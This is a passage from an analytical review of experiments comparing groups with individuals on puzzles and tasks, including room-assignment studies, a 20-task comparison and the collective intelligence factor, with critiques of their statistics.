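The crowd's method was slow. Michigan Public (2025) reports that each side had 24 hours per move and the game lasted six weeks.

### Feedback, thinking time and waiting

Steinbock and colleagues offer three explanations for their results: members saw one another's votes, the procedure gave them time to think, and everyone had to wait for the slowest voter. The first two could explain the better solutions. The third mainly explains the delay, though waiting also gives faster members more time to study the board.

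Seeing the votes could help the group by prompting a player to consider a move they had missed. It could also hurt the group if players copy the first few voters instead of choosing for themselves, because five votes would then contain less information than five independent judgements.

The evidence for thinking time is better, because researchers have slowed down people who work alone. O'Hara and Payne (1999), in *Planning and the user interface*, locked the controls of the 8-puzzle for a while after each move. Players planned more and found shorter solutions. Waldron, Patrick and colleagues (2006), in *Planning with Information Access Costs in Mind*, got a similar result with 72 students who slid coloured blocks around a four-by-four grid. Some pressed an arrow key to move a block, while others typed a command, which took about 2.5 seconds longer. Typing cut the average solution from 44.6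 moves to 35.8.

On hard puzzles, the voting groups seem to have spent eight to fourteen times as long on each move as solo players. This estimate comes from dividing the average times by the average numbers of moves, and it depends on whether the figures count all moves or only extra ones. Some of the groups' advantage could therefore come from slowing down, which a person can do alone.

A shorter delay can work better than a longer one. *A Study of User Behavior in Problemsolving with an Interactive Computer* (Seven, Boehm and Watson, 1971) describes an experiment in which people solved a planning problem on a computer that locked some of them out between trials. Those locked out for five minutes did better work in less time than those with free access, but an eight-minute lockout was disruptive. How people use the time also matters. Chambers made 8-puzzle players enter at least three moves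 at once and found no overall gain. But in later experiments with a scoreboard that rewarded longer plans, players solved the puzzles more efficiently without taking longer in total.

An experiment could separate these explanations by giving the same boards to people in four conditions:

1. They play alone at their own pace.
2. They play alone, but with as much time for each move as a group takes.
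3. They vote in groups without seeing one another's votes.
4. They vote in groups and see the votes.

Comparing the first two conditions would measure the effect of thinking time. The third condition would add the effect of combining votes, and the fourth would add the effect of seeing the votes. Researchers could also label every vote good or bad, including votes for moves that lost the vote, to find out whether members chose better moves or counting the votes merely cancelled out their mistakes.

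The effect of waiting for every vote needs a separate test. Once three of five members have voted for the same move, the other two cannot change the result, so the software could often play the move before everyone has voted. Comparing this procedure with the original would show whether waiting for the slowest members had given the others useful time to think.

Waiting also depends on the task. In *Solving Pictorial Jigsaw Puzzle by Stigmergy-inspired Internet-based Human Collective Intelligence* (2018), players worked on a jigsaw in parallel, and larger groups finished sooner. Two or three players worked nearly 50 per cent faster than one. Several people can join different parts of a jigsaw at the same time, but the 8-puzzle has only one gap, so its moves must be made one at a time.

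## Room-assignment experiments that raise complexity within one task

Room assignment resembles both the jigsaw and the 8-puzzle. Several people can move different students at the same time, but one person's move can break a rule that another's has just satisfied. Almaatouq and colleagues used this task to compare groups with individuals at five levels of complexity, keeping the kind of puzzle, group size and means of communication the same.

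The puzzles differ in their numbers of students (*N*), rooms (*M*) and constraints (*Q*), and each broken constraint deducts 100 points from the score. A constraint may, for example, require two students to be neighbours or forbid them to share a room. If any number of students can share a room, a puzzle with six students and four rooms has 4⁶, or 4,096, possible assignments. One with 18 students and eight rooms has 8¹⁸, or about 18 quadrillion, which would take a computer about 570 years to check at a million assignments a second.

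### How constraints create local peaks

In a tiny invented version of the puzzle, students A, B and C go into two rooms. A is worth 45 points in room 1 and 60 in room 2, B is worth 45 and 50, and C is worth 20 and 70. A and B must share a room, and A and C must not. There are eight possible assignments:

| Room 1 | Room 2 | Points | Constraints broken | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nobody | A, B, C | 180 | 1 | 80 |
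| C | A, B | 130 | 0 | 130 |
| B | A, C | 175 | 2 | −25 |
| A | B, C | 165 | 1 | 65 |
| B, C | A | 125 | 1 | 25 |
| A, C | B | 115 | 2 | −85 |
| A, B | C | 160 | 0 | 160 |
| A, B, C | nobody | 110 | 1 | 10 |

Without the constraints, every student would go to room 2 and the puzzle would have a single peak. With them, a solver who starts by putting everyone in room 2 scores 80. Moving C to room 1 raises the score to 130, and from there moving any one student lowers it. The best assignment scores 160, but to reach it the solver has to move all three students and accept scores of 80 and 65 on the way.

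A solver who stops at 130 has 81 per cent of the maximum score and no obvious sign that a better assignment exists. Three people could get past 130 by agreeing to move one student each at the same time, but if each considers only moves that immediately raise the score, they will be as stuck as one person.

### Two phases and four benchmarks

In the first phase, 1,200 people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, each solved five room-assignment puzzles alone, three very simple and two moderately complex. They also took Reading the Mind in the Eyes, a test of social perceptiveness in which they chose one of four words to describe the emotion in each of 36 pairs of eyes.

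The researchers invited everyone back and accepted the first 828 who returned and passed the attention checks. They sorted these people into six blocks by skill and social perceptiveness, then randomly assigned the members of each block to work alone or in groups of three. This kept the two conditions comparable and produced enough unusual groups, such as three highly skilled people. Removing incomplete data left 196 groups and 234 individuals. Each group or individual solved five new puzzles, one at each level from very low to very high complexity, in random order and with up to ten minutes for each. Group members communicated by text chat, and each could move students on the shared board.

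Almaatouq and colleagues formed nominal groups by drawing three individuals at random from the same block. They compared the interacting groups with four benchmarks from each nominal group: a randomly chosen member, and the members with the highest score, the shortest time and the best efficiency in the first phase.

The last three are the people a manager would have picked in advance, who may not be the ones who turned out to be best. So when a group matches "the fastest member", one of the other two people in the nominal group might still have finished sooner.

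### Quality, speed and efficiency

People found more complex puzzles harder. From the simplest puzzle to the most complex, the average score fell from about 95 to 85 per cent of the maximum, and the average time rose from two minutes to six. The ten-point drop covers about half the range in which most scores lay, since solvers reached at least 80 per cent in more than 85 per cent of attempts.

The results for groups depended on the measure:

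| Groups compared with | Quality, all levels together | Speed, most complex puzzle | Efficiency, most complex puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random member | higher | faster | more efficient |
| Highest-scoring member | slightly lower | faster | more efficient |
| Fastest member | higher | about the same | more efficient |
| Most efficient member | higher | about the same | more efficient |

Groups had a weak advantage in quality, scoring about 0.13 standard deviations above a random member (P = .013), but not a strong one, as they scored about 0.08 below the highest-scoring member (P = .047). Both differences are small, and the confidence interval for the deficit (0.001 to 0.159) only just excludes zero. The safest reading is that groups came close to their highest-scoring member but did not surpass them.

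On simple puzzles, groups were no faster than a random member or the highest-scoring one, and they were considerably less efficient than the members picked for their records. As the puzzles became more complex, groups surpassed more of the four benchmarks, and on the most complex puzzle they were more efficient than all of them. Almaatouq and colleagues compare this with an experiment in which ant colonies were better than single ants at telling two options apart when the options were similar, but not when the difference was obvious.

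Groups could be the most efficient without being the best at quality or speed, because no single benchmark was best at both. Suppose that on a complex puzzle the fastest member scores 84 per cent in 5 minutes, the highest-scoring member 90 per cent in 7, and the group 88 per cent in 5. Their efficiencies are 16.8, 12.9 and 17.6 per cent per minute. The group is the most efficient because it produces a better solution than the fastest member in the same time, though it uses three times as much person-time as that member.

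*The Task Space*, which also covers a later rerun of this task as one of twenty, describes the 2021 result as showing that groups outperform individuals only when complexity is high enough. That is true of speed and efficiency. In quality, groups scored higher than a randomly chosen member but lower than the highest-scoring member at both simple and complex levels.

This distinction weakens one conclusion that Almaatouq and colleagues draw. They suggest that earlier studies found more process losses than gains because laboratory tasks are usually very simple. But most of those studies measured how often groups were right or how good their answers were, and Almaatouq and colleagues' own experiment shows no reversal in quality as complexity rises. Simple tasks may explain why groups looked slow in the laboratory, but they do not explain as well why groups so rarely gave better answers than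 their best members.

It is also unclear which part of complexity helped the groups. The larger puzzles have more students, rooms and constraints. Extra students give members more to do in parallel, while extra constraints make their moves interfere with one another. These changes should have opposite effects, by the reasoning behind Lorge and Solomon's stage model and the simulations on rugged landscapes. Adding constraints while keeping the number of students fixed would separate the two effects. The second phase also used only one puzzle per level, so a quirk of that puzzle could be mistaken for an effect of complexity, though this is less likely to explain a steady trend across five levels.

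### Where groups gained and lost time

Because the software recorded when every move happened, Almaatouq and colleagues could separate groups' gains from their losses. They divided each attempt into four parts:

- *T₁*, the time until the first solution, where any placement of students counts as a solution;
- *T₂*, the time from the first solution to the best one the solver ever found;
- *T₃*, the time from the best solution to the last one, which they call excess exploration;
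- *T₄*, the time from the last solution until the solver submits it.

They then compared groups with the random member of a nominal group:

*benefit = (T₁ alone − T₁ group) + (T₂ alone − T₂ group)*

*cost = (T₃ group − T₃ alone) + (T₄ group − T₄ alone)*

The following invented times, in minutes, reproduce the pattern they found:

| | *T₁* | *T₂* | *T₃* | *T₄* | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple puzzle, one person | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
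| Simple puzzle, group | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 2.5 |
| Complex puzzle, one person | 0.6 | 4.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 6.0 |
| Complex puzzle, group | 0.5 | 3.3 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 5.4 |

Working as a group adds 0.6 minutes on both puzzles. It saves 0.1 minutes on the simple puzzle and 1.2 on the complex one, so the group finishes 0.5 minutes late on the first and 0.6 minutes early on the second. In the experiment, too, the drawback of working in a group stayed roughly constant as complexity increased, while the benefit grew and began to exceed the drawback at intermediate complexity.

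Most of the growth came from *T₂*, the longest part of an attempt. Groups took about a quarter of a standard deviation longer than the fastest and most efficient members to reach their best solution on the simplest puzzle, but were quicker by a similar margin on the most complex one.

Subtracting the time lost from the time gained gives the difference in total time, so the change of sign only means that groups became faster than the average individual. Dividing that difference into parts shows where the minutes went. These gains and losses measure only time, whereas Steiner's equation applies to any kind of productivity, so a group can show a large gain here and still submit a worse solution.

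Groups produced a first solution faster than individuals at every level of complexity. Almaatouq and colleagues speculate that people in groups feel less responsible for a bad decision and so act sooner. A simpler possibility is that a group's first solution comes from its fastest member, so groups would start sooner even if nobody behaved differently. If three people would make their first moves after 20, 30 and 40 seconds, the group's first solution would appear after 20 seconds, while the average individual's would appear after 30.

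The paper offers three explanations for the groups' faster progress towards the best solution. Members may divide the work, they may settle for a good enough solution sooner, or one may plan while another makes the moves. The chat logs contain some signs of divided work and of settling, but the experiment cannot separate the three explanations.

"Excess exploration" is a harsh name for *T₃*, because solvers don't know when they have found their best solution. In the three-student puzzle, someone who stops at 130 has no excess exploration, while someone who reaches 160 and then checks two alternatives does, though the checking looks wasteful only in hindsight. *T₄* is easier to interpret, since nothing on the board changes while the members decide whether to submit. Almaatouq and colleagues suggest appointing a leader who can submit alone, which would remove the wait for agreement but also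 a last chance to object. They preregistered their main comparisons, but this analysis of time was exploratory, so it needs to be tested on new data.

### A broader search that found no better solutions

Groups tried more assignments than any of the four benchmarks, and tried them faster. They also moved further from their first complete assignment. The researchers measured this distance as the largest number of students whose rooms differed between that assignment and any later one. In the three-student puzzle, a solver who goes from the local peak at 130 to the best assignment has moved all three students, a distance of three.

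Some of this advantage comes simply from having three people moving students instead of the one in each benchmark. A group would produce more assignments even if its members ignored one another, and with more assignments, one is more likely to lie far from the start. A fairer comparison would have counted all the assignments tried by three people working separately. The share of assignments close to the final one and the share that broke a constraint are less open to this objection because they are percentages. On both measures, groups also appeared to explore more broadly.

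Yet the groups did not find better solutions than the highest-scoring member. Their submitted scores were lower partly because they failed to submit the best solution they had found about 14 per cent of the time, compared with about 6 per cent for the highest-scoring individuals. Any member's move changed the shared board, so a good assignment could disappear before the others noticed how good it was. When Almaatouq and colleagues compared the best solutions found, whether or not they were submitted, the remaining difference was not significant (P = .268). A button that restored the best assignment so far would probably be an easy way to recover most of this loss.

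It is unclear why groups gained so little from so much extra search. The highest-scoring individuals may have understood the puzzle better and rejected poor assignments in their heads, so they needed fewer moves. Group members may also have had different goals, with one trying to raise the score and another trying to finish. Or they may have lost patience before a broad search could help. They usually had time left, since even the most complex puzzle took about six of the ten minutes.

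### How much the members' skill matters

Almaatouq, Alsobay and colleagues (2023), in *The Effects of Group Composition and Dynamics on Collective Performance*, studied why some of the same 196 groups did better than others. They compared four attributes: the members' average skill, the spread of their skill, their average social perceptiveness, and whether they approached the puzzle in different ways. They measured each person's skill by their total score on the two moderately complex puzzles in the first phase.

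A survey question divided people into two styles. "Optimizers" prefer to put every student in the room where they earn the most points and then fix the conflicts, while "resolvers" prefer to place the students with conflicts first and then look for more points. In the three-student puzzle, an optimizer starts with everyone in room 2 and easily gets stuck at 130 points. A resolver finds that only two assignments satisfy both constraints and can choose the one worth 160. Groups with both kinds of people did not score significantly higher than other groups, although the mix might seem to be an advantage.

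A group's score was about 0.40 standard deviations higher when its average skill was one standard deviation higher, compared with 0.16 for the spread of skill and 0.13 for social perceptiveness. The effect of spread gives some support to Hong and Page's emphasis on diversity, but it may arise because a group with more spread often has a better best member. For example, members with skills of 70, 80 and 90 have the same average as three members at 80, but their best member is better. A group that relies on its best member would gain from this whether or not the others contributed different ideas. Average skill and spread are also hard to separate, because members who all score near the maximum cannot differ much.

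The researchers then tested how well such attributes predict the scores of groups not used to fit the models. A simple model accounted for 24 per cent of the variation. An automated search through 100 models, which used 19 features including age, gender and detailed first-phase results, produced one that accounted for 45 per cent. To see which attributes the predictions relied on, the researchers shuffled one attribute at a time among the groups and measured how much accuracy fell. Shuffling average skill reduced accuracy about five times as much as shuffling the spread of skill, and nearly 12 times as much as shuffling social perceptiveness.

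Even the best model left more than half of the variation unexplained, even though the task was controlled and members had already practised it. A manager who picks people by their record can therefore improve a group's prospects but cannot predict its result. None of the four attributes had a detectable effect on time or efficiency, and the more skilled groups were, if anything, slower.

Groups that exchanged more messages took longer and did not score higher. Talking may still have helped, since a group that is stuck has more reason to talk. Groups whose members alternated more were faster but scored no differently. Almaatouq and colleagues measured alternation by dividing the number of turns by the number of moves, where a turn is an uninterrupted series of moves by one person. If three people make ten moves each in three uninterrupted blocks, the index is 3/30, or 0.1, and if they switch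 after every move it is 1. Quick alternation may save time because one person can think while another acts. But nobody assigned groups to send more messages or alternate more, so other differences between the groups could explain both results.

### Sharing the load on working memory

Research on learning offers a reason why groups should gain more as tasks become more complex. Working memory, the information a person can keep in mind, holds only about four new items, and people lose them within 30 seconds unless they rehearse them. Kirschner, Paas and Kirschner (2011), in *Task complexity as a driver for collaborative learning efficiency*, argue that a group can spread the items of a problem over several working memories. However, its members have to put effort into sharing what they know and coordinating what they do. This effort brings no benefit on a simple task, where one person can hold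 all the items, but on a complex task the benefit of dividing them up should outweigh the effort.

They tested the idea on 83 Dutch pupils, aged about 15 and a half on average, who learned to solve heredity problems either alone or in groups. Working out a child's likely eye colour, for instance, may require combining the mother's blue eyes, the father's brown eyes and the dominance of brown over blue. Simple problems required three such pieces of information and complex ones nine.

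Kirschner and colleagues' efficiency measure has nothing to do with the clock. It compares a person's performance with the mental effort that person reports:

*E = (P − R) / √2*

Here *P* is performance and *R* is reported effort, each in standard deviations above or below the average. As predicted, group members learned more efficiently from complex problems and individuals from simple ones. The researchers call this the collective working memory effect.

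The result resembles the pattern in the room-assignment times, where the burden of working in a group stays roughly constant while the benefit grows. But the formula treats lower effort as equivalent to better performance. A pupil with average performance and effort one standard deviation below average gets 0.71, the same as a pupil with average effort and performance one standard deviation above. Low effort may mean that the group shared the load, or that this pupil left the work to the others, which Steiner would call a process loss. The study also compares group members with pupils working alone rather than with the best of several, so it cannot show a strong group advantage.

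Memory may matter less in room assignment than in heredity problems, because the screen shows where every student is. Solvers still have to think through the consequences of several moves at once.

### Room assignment by video call

Nederhand, Kervers and colleagues (2026), in *Better together?*, combined the two lines of research. They gave room-assignment puzzles to 85 people in the Netherlands, mostly students, and asked how much mental effort the puzzles took. People worked alone or in groups of three on Microsoft Teams, with cameras and microphones on. The simple puzzles had six students, four rooms and two constraints. The complex ones had eight students, six rooms and eight constraints.

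The evidence for a collective working memory effect was already mixed by the time of this study. Nederhand and colleagues cite experiments in which pupils studied worked examples, or finished solutions, and individuals did better than groups on complex material. In another experiment, learners who already knew a lot did worse on complex tasks when they collaborated. This fits the theory reasonably well, because an experienced person can treat many details as one familiar item and so relies less on other people's memories.

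In the video-call study, groups did better on the simple puzzles. The scores are shares of the maximum, and the effort ratings run from 1 to 9:

| | Score alone | Score in groups | Effort alone | Effort in groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple puzzles | 0.94 | 1.00 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| Complex puzzles | 0.94 | 0.90 | 5.0 | 4.6 |

The difference was significant on simple puzzles (p = .002) but narrowly missed significance on complex ones (p = .052). Nederhand and colleagues nevertheless conclude that collaboration reduced performance on complex tasks and that working alone is best for such tasks, which is a firmer conclusion than their data support. Neither reported effort nor the efficiency measure based on it showed a significant reversal.

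The evidence is weaker still because the researchers analysed group members as separate people, although the three members of each group produced one joint answer. Each group condition had 21 participants in seven groups. The difference on complex puzzles is about 1.7 times its standard error if the 21 participants are treated as independent, but only about 1.0 times if the seven groups are the units, and chance would often produce a difference of that size. The researchers had planned for 152 participants but could not recruit that many.

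All seven groups scored perfectly on the simple puzzles, but they could have done so without benefiting from discussion. Suppose an individual solves four out of five simple puzzles perfectly and scores 0.70 on the fifth. This matches the individuals' average of 0.94 and their reported standard deviation of 0.12 on these puzzles. If three such people work independently, at least one will find a perfect solution to any given puzzle 99 per cent of the time. Seven sets of three would then have about a three in four chance of a perfect record on all five puzzles. The study had no such nominal groups to compare with the real ones.

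Nederhand and colleagues dropped a sixth simple puzzle because individuals did unusually badly on it, averaging 0.62. Including it would have lowered the individuals' average on simple puzzles to about 0.89. With scores this close to the maximum, one such puzzle can change a comparison considerably.

The two studies conflict less than Nederhand and colleagues suggest in presenting their results as the opposite of those from 2021. In the 2021 experiment, complexity reversed the comparison between groups and individuals in speed and efficiency, but the video-call study did not measure time. The 2021 groups also outscored the average individual in solution quality on simple puzzles, as well as on complex ones. The "complex" puzzles of 2026 were close to the moderate level of 2021, around which the earlier groups' gains and losses in time roughly cancelled out. The video groups might have had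 more to gain from a puzzle with 18 students.

Nederhand and colleagues suggest that text chat may suit this kind of work better than video, perhaps because people on a call contribute less and let one member lead. Effort ratings on the complex puzzles did vary more among group members than among individuals, which would fit some members working hard while others did not, but nobody measured this directly. The setups also differed. In 2021, three people could move different students at the same time, whereas on the video calls one member shared a screen for everyone. If only that person could move the students, the group could not work in parallel, and text chat with a single shared screen might have produced the same scores.

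## Experiments across many tasks

The two room-assignment studies used versions of the same puzzle but suggested different effects of difficulty on groups. Results from different tasks are even harder to compare. In the experiment behind *The Task Space*, groups beat their best member at building words from letters but not at Whac-a-Mole, a game of hitting targets as they pop up. A researcher who studied only one of these tasks could easily have drawn the wrong general conclusion. Hu and colleagues therefore ran 20 tasks on the same platform with 1,231 people, who worked alone, in threes or in sixes.

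### Why a result may not carry over

Researchers have long sorted tasks into types, in the hope that a result for one task will hold for others of its type. Hu and colleagues found 15 such schemes, which often conflict. Psychologist Joseph McGrath's 1984 scheme puts crosswords and algebra problems in one category because both have correct answers. A 1999 scheme separates them because an algebra problem has one clear answer, while several words may seem to fit a crossword clue.

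The two tasks also differ in ways that could affect how well a group does. People can fill in different corners of a crossword at the same time, and one person's vocabulary can make up for gaps in another's, whereas the steps of an algebra problem usually have to be done in order.

An experiment on one puzzle has a sample of one task, however many people take part. If experiments on two different tasks disagree, it is hard to know whether one experiment went wrong or the results differ because the tasks do.

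### Describing 102 tasks by 24 features

Hu and colleagues collected 102 tasks from published research and described each by 24 features, mostly taken from five earlier schemes. Each feature is a question about the task, such as whether it has an objectively correct solution, whether it is useful for members to work on separate parts, whether members will be unsure that their method will succeed, and how much of the effort is creative thinking.

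A panel of 121 online workers, who had first passed a test, rated the tasks on 23 of the questions, with about 23 raters for each task. The researchers themselves rated the tasks on the last question, whether members pursue different goals.

The average ratings, which run from 0 to 1, serve as coordinates on a map, so researchers can calculate the distance between any two tasks. For example, if the only features were having a correct answer and needing creativity, a word puzzle might score 0.9 and 0.4, an algebra problem 1.0 and 0.1, and writing a slogan 0.1 and 0.9. The word puzzle would then be 0.32 from the algebra problem and 0.94 from the slogan. The University of Pennsylvania hosts a public version of the map, which researchers can use to test whether a finding holds across tasks that lie far apart.

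### Twenty tasks, alone and in groups

Each of the 20 tasks had versions of low, medium and high complexity. In Word Construction, for example, the harder versions used letters that form fewer valid words. The 193 individuals, 134 groups of three and 106 groups of six each worked on five tasks. Combining the 20 tasks with three complexity levels and three ways of working gave 180 conditions, 120 for groups and 60 for individuals as a comparison.

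Groups beat a random member of a nominal group in 19 of the 20 tasks and in 93 per cent of the group conditions. They beat the best member in only 5 tasks and 26 per cent of conditions. Across conditions, groups ranged from three times worse than the best member to 60 per cent better. The table shows some of the contrasts.

| Task | Groups against a random member | Groups against the best member |
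|---|---|---|
| Word Construction | better | better |
| Recall Association | better | better |
| Typing | better | no better |
| Room Assignment | better | no better |
| Whac-a-Mole | little or no advantage | no better |
| Random Dot Motion | little or no advantage | no better |

The overall pattern rests on far more evidence than the result for any one condition. Each group condition had about 30 groups on average, and about 48 people worked alone on each task, enough for only eight nominal groups of six with no shared members. Repeating the experiment could therefore easily reverse the result in a condition where groups performed close to the level of their best member.

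### How strict the best-member benchmark is

The 2021 room-assignment experiment picked the best member by earlier scores. Hu and colleagues used whoever did best on the task itself, which is a stricter benchmark because the top score includes luck and rises with group size. Groups beat this benchmark on 5 of the 20 tasks, but a manager would not necessarily do better on the other 15 by picking one person beforehand.

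On tasks where contributions add up, however, the same benchmark is easy to beat. Suppose three people working separately find 20, 18 and 16 words, and their combined list has 35 different words. If they find 28 words as a group, they beat their best member by 40 per cent but find 20 per cent fewer words than they did separately.

Something like this may have happened in Putting Food Into Categories, a task in which people think of ways to group food items. Groups produced 1.6 times as many ideas as the best individual. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that this is fewer than the members could produce if each contributed as much as the best individual, and they say this helps explain an apparent conflict with earlier research. Brainstorming studies usually compare a group with the pooled ideas of people working separately, and groups tend to do worse by that standard.

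So some of the five strong advantages may come from having more people working, with little or no gain from interaction. This is less of a concern for a puzzle with a single indivisible answer, because a second copy of the right answer adds nothing.

### Difficulty helps groups on one task and hurts them on another

In Room Assignment, the weak group advantage again grew with complexity (slope β = 0.114, p < .001), but groups still had no strong advantage.

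Whac-a-Mole showed the opposite trend. As it became more complex, groups performed worse relative to both a random member (β = −0.176) and their best member (β = −0.107). A plausible reason is that members get in one another's way when they have to react quickly and have no time to agree on who will hit which target. Room Assignment leaves more time to divide the work. The effects of complexity and group size also varied across the other tasks.

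Comparing these slopes requires care because "complexity" means something different in each task. Adding students and constraints to a room puzzle differs greatly from removing valid words from a word puzzle, so a step from low to medium complexity in one is not equal to the same step in the other.

Expressing group advantage as a ratio of scores can also make it seem to grow as a task gets harder. If a group scores 95 and an individual 90 on an easy version, the ratio is 1.06. If they score 25 and 20 on a hard version, the ratio is 1.25, though the gap is still five points. This could exaggerate a rising trend, but it would not explain why the groups' advantage fell in Whac-a-Mole.

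Practice may also have affected the results. People first did a trivial practice version and then, apparently in this order, the low, medium and high versions. By the time they reached the hardest one, group members had already worked together on the task three times. If groups gain more from practice than individuals do, some of the apparent effect of difficulty in Room Assignment could be due to practice. The 2021 experiment avoided this problem by putting its five puzzles in random order.

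### Predicting the result on five unseen tasks

If task features matter, they should help predict how groups will do on a new task. Hu and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the first 15 tasks and used it to predict group advantage on the remaining five.

The model gives a weight to each of 26 inputs (the 24 features, group size and complexity) and to each pair of inputs. A pair can capture, for example, whether creativity helps groups only when answers are easy to check. There are 325 pairs, but the first 15 tasks supplied only 90 group conditions. With so many weights, a model could fit almost any results by accident, so the method shrinks weights that add little and sets many of them to zero.

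The researchers compared this model with two that used McGrath's scheme, one that sorted tasks into McGrath's types and one that used ratings of the features behind those types. They also tried always predicting the average of the first 15 tasks. The table gives the typical size of each method's errors, with large errors counting for more.

| Basis of the prediction | Error for strong advantage | Error for weak advantage |
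|---|---|---|
| Average of the first 15 tasks | about 0.4 | about 0.8 |
| McGrath's types | 0.37 | 0.77 |
| Ratings of McGrath's features | 0.31 | 0.76 |
| All 24 features | 0.28 | 0.58 |

Knowing the 24 features of a task clearly helped, while knowing its type hardly did. According to MIT Sloan's *How can managers best design teams and tasks?* (2026), a press release about the study, the task accounts for 40 to 43 per cent of the variance in the outcome. The errors in the table give a similar figure, since 0.28² is 43 per cent smaller than 0.37².

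Even so, the predictions are rough. A ratio of 1 means that a group does as well as its best member. If the model predicts 1.1, a typical error would put the true ratio at about 0.8 or 1.4, so the model will often be wrong about whether the group or its best member does better.

The test also used only five new tasks. The researchers repeatedly resampled the results from these tasks to judge whether the differences between models could be due to chance. This accounts for random variation in the results but not for the choice of tasks, and another five might have been easier or harder to predict.

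### Why checkable answers matter most

Hu and colleagues ranked the features with the same kind of shuffling test that Almaatouq and colleagues had used on members' attributes. Demonstrable correctness mattered most, accounting for about 20 per cent of the model's error measure for strong advantage and 15 per cent for weak advantage. Creativity came second, at just over 10 per cent for both, and no other feature exceeded about 5 per cent.

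Demonstrable correctness had an advantage in this ranking because it combined seven closely related features, while the others combined at most two. Shuffling seven columns of data at once removes more information than shuffling one. Combining them was still reasonable, because shuffling the seven near-copies one at a time would have made each look unimportant.

Groups did better on tasks they could divide into parts, and worse on tasks where nobody could be sure whether a solution would work. Unscramble Words, in which people solve anagrams, gave one of the largest group advantages, while Moral Reasoning, which asks for a judgement on a moral dilemma, gave one of the smallest. This pattern fits the experiments on logic puzzles. When members can check an answer, they can adopt it at once.

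Word Construction and Advertisement Writing, two creative tasks that McGrath's scheme puts in the same category, show the same contrast. Groups beat their best member on the first but not on the second. Anyone can tell whether a string of letters is an English word, so each member can add words to the list without asking the others. Judging which advertisement will attract more customers is much harder, and the groups spent their time debating it. Hu told Knowledge at Wharton that pooling different perspectives on an ambiguous problem is a "double-edged sword", because the process is slow and can lead to conflict.

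MIT Sloan describes the findings a little differently, saying that individuals tended to outperform teams on more creative or open-ended tasks. In the model, creativity by itself was associated with a larger group advantage. Groups did worse relative to individuals on tasks without a checkable answer, whether or not those tasks were creative.

These results don't prove that checkable answers cause the advantage. Hu and colleagues assigned people to tasks at random, but they did not vary one feature of a task while holding the others constant. Word Construction differs from Advertisement Writing not only in checkability. It is also easier to divide, and a longer list of words is always better, whereas a second advertisement may be useless.

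An experiment could separate these explanations by giving everyone the same letters and varying only the feedback. Software would confirm each valid word immediately in one condition and show only a final score in the other. Using letters that form obscure words would make the feedback matter, since people already recognise common words. If checking is what helps groups, immediate feedback should help them more than it helps individuals.

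### A general ability of groups

The differences between tasks seem hard to reconcile with a well-known claim that some groups are good at nearly everything. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the ability behind this pattern general intelligence. Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010), in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, looked for the same pattern in groups and called what they found collective intelligence, or *c*.

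In the first study, 40 groups of three worked on visual puzzles, brainstorming, moral judgements, a shopping plan and a typing task. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others, with an average correlation of 0.28. The researchers then used factor analysis to find a single score that captured as much as possible of the differences between groups. This score accounted for 43 per cent of the variation, and the next factor for only 18 per cent. Groups with a higher score also did better at draughts against a computer (r = .52). A second study, with 152 groups of two to five people, gave similar figures of 44 and 20 per cent.

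Across the two studies, a group's score correlated only weakly with the average intelligence of its members (r = .15) and with that of its most intelligent member (r = .19). Groups scored higher when their members did better on the Reading the Mind in the Eyes test and when they took more equal turns speaking. Groups with more women also scored higher, mostly because the women did better on the eyes test.

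### What 43 per cent means

The headline percentage is less impressive than it sounds, because part of it is built into the method. If *k* tasks all have the same positive correlation *r* with one another, the first factor in this kind of calculation accounts for this share of the variation:

*share = [1 + (k − 1)r] / k*

If scores on five tasks all correlate with one another at 0.28, a single factor explains 42 per cent of the variance, almost exactly what Woolley and colleagues found. If the five tasks were unrelated, a single factor would still explain 20 per cent, because it could be identical to the score on one of them.

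In *g versus c*, Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021) calculated a stricter figure that leaves out what is unique to each task. It was 31 per cent in the first study and 22 per cent in the second, and it averaged about 30 per cent across the samples they could examine.

Some statisticians recommend at least 50 per cent on this measure. But a standard test of individual intelligence also reached only 30 per cent in one of the samples, so a threshold that rules out collective intelligence may also rule out much of the evidence for individual intelligence.

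Credé and Howardson (2017) reanalysed data from six samples in *The Structure of Group Task Performance*. According to Rowe and colleagues, Credé and Howardson concluded that the data did not support a general factor explaining much of the variation across a wide range of group tasks. In the World Economic Forum's *We've just uncovered a surprising fact about teamwork* (2017), Credé instead points to several separate influences, including leadership, communication and decision-making skills.

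### Replications by the original team and by others

Whether a study confirmed the factor depended heavily on who ran it. Rowe and colleagues found 19 samples, seven of them from researchers unconnected with Woolley and her co-authors. Every attempt by Woolley's team and its collaborators reproduced the factor, whereas the independent attempts all failed at least in part. One of the successes, *Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines?*, found a first factor that explained 49 per cent of the variance in in-person groups and 41 per cent in groups that communicated by text.

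The percentage alone can mislead, as an independent study of online groups by Jordan Barlow and Alan Dennis shows. Their first factor accounted for 42 per cent of the variance, about as much as in the original studies. But they used three tasks, and three unrelated tasks would give 33 per cent. Only half of the correlations between their tasks were positive. In *Collective intelligence is not necessarily present in virtual groups*, Barlow concludes that group performance depends more on the task and on how the group communicates than on its members' intelligence.

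The original team mostly reused its own set of tasks, while others chose new ones, so the difference between research teams need not reflect bias. The factor may be real but limited to certain kinds of task. Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta reached a different conclusion from their three studies. According to *High-performing teams* (Rowe, Hattie and Munro, 2024), individual intelligence accounted for about 80 per cent of the differences between their groups. That would leave little need for a separate group ability to explain those differences.

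*Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021) was the original team's most extensive answer. It combined 22 studies with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups and found strong support for a general factor. How a group worked together was the best predictor of its score, ahead of its members' individual skill. The average correlation between tasks was 0.27, and the factor accounted for 44 per cent of the variation, almost the same as in 2010.

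This settles the doubt about small samples, but doubt about independence remains because all 22 studies came from the team's own research programme. Only about half had been published. The team has since refined its account in *The Structure of Collective Intelligence* (Kommol, Riedl and Woolley, 2025), which analysed the same number of studies and groups and favoured a model with three related factors: memory, attention and reasoning.

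### What collective intelligence implies about best members

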